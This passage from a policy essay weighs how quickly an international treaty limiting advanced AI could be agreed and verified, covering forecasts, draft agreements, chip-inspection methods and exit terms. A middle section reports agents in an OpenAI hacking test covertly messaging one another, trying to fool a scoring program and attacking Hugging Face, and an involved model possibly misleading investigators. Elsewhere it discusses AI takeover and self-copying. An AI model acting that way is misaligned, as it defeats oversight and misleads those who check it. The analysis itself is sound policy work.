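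### Fast and slow forecasts

The fastest detailed forecast of 2026 came from the AI Futures Project five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, they mean that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They calculated that the speed-up METR had found was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI development escapes human control. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given such a system only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. One heavily redacted report moved the forecast by more than a year, so further evidence could easily move it back.

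The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The blogger thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that losing control that year is possible but unlikely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

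Naam doesn't give a date, but his figures allow a rough calculation. The time horizon for real work would have to double about nine times to grow from sixteen minutes to a month. That would take three years at four months per doubling and a little over five at seven months. If it doubled only once a year, it would reach a month in early 2036. A month is an arbitrary mark, chosen because research projects often take at least that long.

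Others reject the whole idea of a runaway. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls it a science fiction trope that no realistic understanding of the technology supports. It adds that AI might help people survive other dangers, for example by designing vaccines quickly, and that a ban would sacrifice that benefit.

None of these forecasters says when the window for action closes. It could stay open after a superhuman AI researcher arrives, because the system might not be misaligned, or people might keep control of it if it was. It could also close earlier, if a less capable system copied itself beyond its developer's reach. The next table therefore assumes four closing dates and compares them with treaties adopted five, nine and thirteen years after the warning of May 2023. Five years is roughly the COVID-19 interval, nine the test-ban interval and thirteen the median.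 A delay counts as "fatal" if governments adopt the treaty after the window closes, "costly" if they adopt it less than four years before, which leaves little time for it to work, and "tolerable" if they adopt it at least four years before.

| Window closes | Closest forecast | Treaty in 2028 (5 years) | Treaty in 2032 (9 years) | Treaty in 2036 (13 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues; Christiano | Fatal | Fatal | Fatal |
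| End of 2029 | Most of those worried about AI takeover | Costly | Fatal | Fatal |
| Early 2036 | Slow growth from Naam's figures | Tolerable | Costly | Fatal |
| After 2050, or never | Those who reject the idea of a runaway | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |

The median delay is too long in every row except the last. Even the five-year column is optimistic, because governments have not yet agreed to negotiate. In the five earlier cases, they took three and a half to seven years to go from that agreement to a treaty. At the fastest pace, if governments agreed to negotiate in December 2026, they would have a treaty in mid-2030, too late for the first two rows.

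Nobody knows which row is correct. If the sceptics are right, waiting does little harm and a hasty ban could do a lot. If Christiano is right, no treaty that follows the usual course can help. The blogger thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it would take too long to address a danger that arrives in 2027, or if it has nothing to offer should the danger come later.

### Do only people have to negotiate?

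Governments need mandates, drafts and ratifications because they want different things and do not trust one another. Copies of one AI model might need none of these, because they could start with the same aims and knowledge and exchange messages in seconds. On this view, slow coordination hinders only people, and AI systems can act together during the months diplomats spend on a definition.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some agents, mostly those whose tasks turned out to be impossible, noticed traces of the others there.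 One began leaving messages in folder names, and others replied.

Within a few hours, more than fifty agents had joined this improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed tasks on. The agents developed rules for stopping or vetoing one another's work. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. On the afternoon of 11 July, less than three days after the first message, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face.

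Governments have never organised anything like this so quickly. The investigation also took far longer than the incident. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August and published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. They could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). They found it unreliable for this and could not rule out that it had misled them.

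But several facts weaken the incident as evidence for the claim about copies. The agents ran on several different models, so they were not all copies of one system. They cooperated because many of them had the same problem: an impossible task and a scoring program to fool. Nothing suggests that they shared an aim beyond the test. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board. Large-scale coordination took hours and days rather than minutes, and the agent that handed out the work complained of duplicated effort.

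The agents also made a collective mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they didn't use them because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had apparently never built that check. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist, so fast communication can spread a mistake as easily as a good plan.

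People also kept control of the machines. Activity on the board dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though the investigators don't know why so many ended then. The incident shows that AI agents can organise faster than people can find out what they are doing, but not that they could keep going once a developer had noticed and wanted to switch them off. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is not sure there will be another such warning before it is too late.

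### Are slow dangers the wrong comparison?

Four of the five historical cases were dangers that built up over years, and governments may have taken years to act partly because they had the time. If they believed they had only months, they might move as fast as they did after Chernobyl.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best available test of this objection. The virus spread within weeks, yet most governments wasted February 2020, and the pandemic treaty took more than five years. Urgency can speed up a limited agreement, such as one requiring states to report nuclear accidents, but there is little evidence that it speeds up agreements that require powerful states to give something up.

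Governments also tend to move quickly only after a disaster. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War. That pattern is tolerable only if the world can recover from the first disaster. AI might cause smaller disasters first, which could frighten governments into acting in time, though the attack on Hugging Face has not yet led to talks on limits.

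Dating the credible warning to Bostrom's 2014 book, rather than to 2023, would not be a reason to expect a treaty soon, even though twelve of the median thirteen years would already have passed. In the earlier cases, governments used the years between warning and treaty to measure the harm, write assessments and agree on a mandate. For AI they still have neither an agreed assessment nor a mandate, so an earlier starting date makes the world's record on AI look worse.

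### Could anyone act without a treaty?

National governments can act much faster than conferences. In 2026 the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, which forced the company to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. No other state had to agree. But the order only restricted who could use those models and did not limit how capable later models could be.

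Ordinary legislation is slower. The European Union took three years to adopt its AI Act after proposing it in 2021. Chesterman recounts that lawmakers had to add rules for systems like ChatGPT in a hurry, because the technology had changed while they were writing the law. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that politicians in Britain and the United States put forward bills in September 2026 to ban *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miotti, who campaigns for these bans, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a national ban needs an international policy to go with it, because such a system would threaten every country wherever someone built it.

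Companies could act even faster, since they can stop a project without parliamentary approval. OpenAI slowed some of its research after the July attack. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was measuring Anthropic's doubled pace at the time. Amodei may well have been sincere, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. A treaty would remove that risk, as DuPont found with CFCs.

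Chesterman notes that a few firms in a few countries control the advanced chips, data centres and models. This concentration is an advantage, and it makes AI more like CFCs than carbon dioxide. Governments can also count and inspect chips, and American export controls have already restricted who can buy them.

The same concentration gives a few governments a veto. The United States has the most influence over the chips and opposes global rules. National controls can also disappear quickly. In January 2025 President Biden's administration restricted exports of the internal data of some advanced models, but Trump's administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Controlling chips may not address the whole problem either. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, so limiting that growth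 alone might not have prevented the acceleration. But AI research assistants need chips to run, so a broader limit on computing would slow them too.

### Switching off the machines

Unlike the earlier dangers, AI has almost no physical inertia. CFCs stay in the air for decades after a government closes the factory that made them, but a computer stops as soon as someone cuts the power. The treaty-to-effect interval could therefore shrink to the time it takes to bring the treaty into force and check that states are complying. Most of that delay would be political, and governments can shorten political delays.

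This holds only while people know where the system is. A trained model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy, and unlike CFC-12, a copy doesn't gradually break down. If a model had leaked, or had copied itself to computers that nobody was watching, closing the original data centre would not remove it. Governments would have to find every copy, because the threat could start again from any they missed. A large model still needs many advanced chips to do much, so a hidden copy could not easily become powerful without using computers that someone owns and pays for. The time people would have to find it depends on how many of these chips nobody supervises, and that number rises each year that governments don't track them.

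## How quickly could a binding AI agreement be made to work?

Governments can do much of the work for a binding AI agreement before there is a decisive warning, meaning evidence strong enough to make the leading AI powers want limits. They can start tracking chips, draft the text, build inspection equipment and settle how the agreement would end. Voluntary guidelines gave negotiators a similar head start after the Chernobyl disaster.

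### Three ways to prepare a text

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its main limits on the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations a chip performs. MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower cap for post-training, which is further training after the main run.

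| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who then monitor it |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

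These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would forbid anyone to train its like again. Sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size would need five years to break the ban:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

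However, it would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days, and the ban would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is probably its most contentious part.

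The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that decides unanimously. A technical body could update the thresholds, and in an emergency its head could change them for up to thirty days without asking the council. This resembles the adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, but is much faster. Governments would have five days to answer a suspicion of cheating. If sanctions and other measures failed, members could launch a cyber or military attack on a facility developing superintelligence.

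*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold, but they would have to accept audits of the model, its security and their own management. If the audits found unacceptable risks, a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work.

Governments could also begin with a framework convention, as Singapore proposed in September 2026, and add the limits in protocols.

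| Approach | Stage it shortens | What it leaves to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Writing the text; later updates | Whether to halt at all; research limits; the use of force |
| Conditional treaty | Agreeing to negotiate, since states need not accept that today's models are dangerous | What counts as an unacceptable risk, and who decides |
| Framework convention | Reaching a first signature | Every limit |

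The conditional treaty looks the easiest to start early, because a government that doubts the danger can join expecting that the pause will never happen. But governments would argue about the danger again when auditors wanted to stop a real and valuable project. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to settle that argument first, so it would save the most time only if leaders had already become convinced of the danger.

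### What would states be agreeing to?

A finished text saves little time if governments disagree about what it should prevent. Even people who want a treaty disagree. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold gap equal to about eight years of improvement in training methods at the rate above.

Computing power is also only an indirect measure of danger. A treaty could instead limit what models are able to do, but testing for that is still immature. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. One suggestion is to decide now which experiment would convince a sceptical government, and then prepare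 to run it. Agreeing on the experiment would be valuable even without a treaty, because governments could then debate a test result instead of predictions.

Some advocates reply that negotiators do not need the details in advance. Nuclear powers shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war and wrote a series of treaties on different parts of the problem. The pandemic talks, by contrast, began with a mandate but no agreement on what the treaty was for.

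The nuclear record supports this only partly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban nuclear weapons. Both governments claimed to want a world without the bomb, but they disagreed about how to get there, and a treaty against its spread came only in 1968. On AI, the American government does not yet accept that anyone should limit development, which is a bigger obstacle than the missing details.

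### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need to confirm that declared chips did what their owners reported, and that nobody was hiding other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate sources of evidence for this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

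New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI guessed that about three factories produce the essential part of nearly all of them. Large data centres are hard to hide because a single H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home. Chips already sold to smaller sites are harder to track, since there are millions of AI chips in the world and no central record of where they are.

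Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the owner lists every job the chips have done, and inspectors repeat a sample of them in a data centre both sides trust. If the results match and the listed jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, too little time is left for a banned training run. But the owner has to reveal code, which may be among a country's most closely guarded secrets.

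Another method, which needs no code, is for inspectors to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. With restricted connections, the chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at joint training. Engineers could probably do this with slightly modified existing equipment, though better methods of training over slow connections would make this less effective.

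### How long the equipment takes

Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how soon each method could be ready:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, their owners and their locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips in declared data centres | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Chips that reveal their rough location by how fast they answer a signal | 2 to 4 years |
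| Secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside each chip | 1 to 2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
| Strong security built into the AI chips themselves | 3 to 5 years, then over a year to replace most older chips |

These figures come from a literature review and conversations with experts, and assume strong political support. Countries can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, so a government willing to let foreign inspectors live beside its data centres could start within months, while one that wants to protect its secrets would have to wait years for the technology.

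The remaining development time shrinks only if somebody does the work. Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed chip-based metering, proof of what a training run involved, and remote off-switches as research projects. Physical inspection and power monitoring were ready for use. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot projects with willing companies, and competitions to defeat the devices. This work doesn't require a treaty, and it could shorten the delay after a decisive warning by two years or more.

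Another reason to begin early is that a pause can become harder to monitor over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond, and would have to pay for closer monitoring.

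In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs too much for the pause to be worth keeping. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would never start. If governments began developing the tamper-proof boxes on the day the pause began, the boxes would be ready in two to three years, which may be too late. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and many come from the AI Futures Project's scenarios, so the exact months matter little. But the model gives good reason to doubt that a pause can rely on human inspectors for long while the number of chips keeps growing.

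### How would the agreement end?

A government is more likely to sign a treaty if it knows how it can leave. This matters especially for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Finke argues that a treaty with no acceptable exit also makes cheating more likely. Finke compared major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that their exit terms mostly cover what happens if a state wants to leave early. None specifies the conditions under which its restrictions would end because they had achieved their purpose.

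One solution is an expiry date, and the random sample of agreements described earlier suggests it would also speed up the talks. But if AI companies expected the limits to expire, they could spend the final year preparing to race. Ending the limits after a period without AI accidents would also be risky, because such a period would show only that the permitted systems were safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

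Finke recommends a compromise:

- The limits last five years.
- During that time, a new organisation works out what would make further development safe, covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society.
- If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end.
- A state can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

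This reverses the usual framework convention, because Finke would impose the limits at once and negotiate later about when to lift them. The four months roughly match the fastest construction time for a leading data centre. A shorter notice period reassures a country that fears an outsider may overtake it, but gives the remaining members less time to react.

MIRI's draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and to cooperate while the others make sure it cannot build superintelligence. The draft has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last decades. These terms protect better against a sudden race than Finke's, but many governments would find them much harder to accept. Under Finke's version, a country that wants to resume development could refuse every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension.

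The AI Futures Project suggests a more physical safeguard. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview, each power could build its new data centres in third countries, or give its rival a switch to disable them. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing. This would remove much of the reward for leaving, but each government would have to give its main rival the power to switch off part of its economy.

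### Who should go first?

The case for starting with the United States and China is that only they can stop the leading projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for a third to catch up, which is long enough to bring others into the agreement. Two governments can also bargain faster than 190. In the test-ban talks, the three powers reached agreement quickly once they wanted a deal.

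*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, takes this route, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each government regulates its own companies and checks the other's, without a global regulator. According to the interview summary, about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that owners could declare, and the first inspection hardware would cost a few billion dollars.

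Either government can block this approach, and the American government currently opposes binding rules. Middle powers could act in the meantime, as Sweden and Norway did on acid rain. Some of them control parts of the chip supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

But middle powers cannot limit models that they do not build. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines or Taiwan withheld chips to force a treaty, it would risk retaliation from governments it depends on for trade or defence. Middle powers can probably contribute most by funding the inspection research, hosting the trusted data centres and agreeing on a text that the United States and China could later adopt. This would shorten the stages that can be prepared in advance, but the two leading powers would still have to decide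 whether to accept limits.

### A forecast of four and a half years

In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest forecast how long an agreement to oversee advanced AI would take, counting from a "risk awareness moment" when policymakers in the United States or China become worried enough for extreme measures to be possible. Guest estimated that the United States, its allies and China could reach an agreement about four years after that moment, with a 70 per cent chance that it would enter into force within another six months. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was that moment, Guest's timeline would put the agreement in force around the start of 2031.

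Another forecaster used Guest's figures to estimate at least a 40 per cent chance that an agreement would come in time to matter. The forecaster listed reasons for and against each step, weighted them and combined the results. The forecaster had first guessed that the talks would take only one or two years, but deferred to Guest's longer research, so the two forecasts do not confirm each other.

Four years is at least consistent with the earlier cases, where governments took three and a half to seven years from mandate to adoption. The 40 per cent figure deserves much less weight because it depended on doubts that transformative AI would come soon, and a literature review from that time had put the middle estimate at 2045. It is also unclear whether a risk awareness moment has happened. The same forecaster gave the United States a 44 per cent chance of having already reached one in 2023,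 three years before its president rejected global rules on AI.

### The case against haste

Governments that write a treaty in a hurry may leave out what they find hardest. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no formal inspection system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' secrets. Fifty years on, the convention still has no formal inspection system, which suggests that states do not always return to fix a weak treaty.

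A member that benefits from a bad rule can also make it permanent by blocking changes. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system in which states coordinate by consensus their export controls on arms and sensitive technology. If a single government could block changes to an AI threshold, the threshold could become useless within a few years. MIRI's draft lets technical staff make the changes, but then unelected officials would decide what research is legal.

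The agreement itself could also concentrate power. Governments would hold lists of chips and researchers, which they could use against critics or competitors. Two countries would control the council, and its rules could give one of them a legal argument for bombing a third country's data centre on disputed intelligence. Baker and colleagues advise limiting checks to very large computing projects, using methods that reveal as little as possible, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

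Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries a risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because, if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon would find this persuasive. Anyone who doubts it would see new surveillance powers introduced to prevent something that was not about to happen. An expiry date would partly address this objection by forcing governments to reconsider rules they made in a hurry.

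### Which stages could shrink to months?

The estimates below are based on the earlier treaties and the published lead times. "Prepared" means a text, trained inspectors and tested devices exist before the decisive warning.

| Stage | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment | Weeks | Months to years |
| Mandate | Weeks, or never | Weeks, or never |
| Agreeing on the text | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 4 years |
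| Entry into force | 1 to 6 months | About 2 years |
| First inspections | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Tamper-proof boxes on existing chips | About 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| Secure new chips in most data centres | Over 1 year | Over 4 years |

A prepared agreement would take three months to a year to get from mandate to first inspections, and an unprepared one would take three and a half to seven years. The short estimate assumes a small group of countries, intrusive human inspectors and leaders who already want the same thing. It also assumes quick approval at home, perhaps by an American president acting without the Senate, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement.

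The time needed to supply the equipment will not fall to months in any case, because factories have to produce devices for millions of chips. Governments could give the mandate within weeks, as they did after Chernobyl, but drafting and engineering cannot guarantee that they will.
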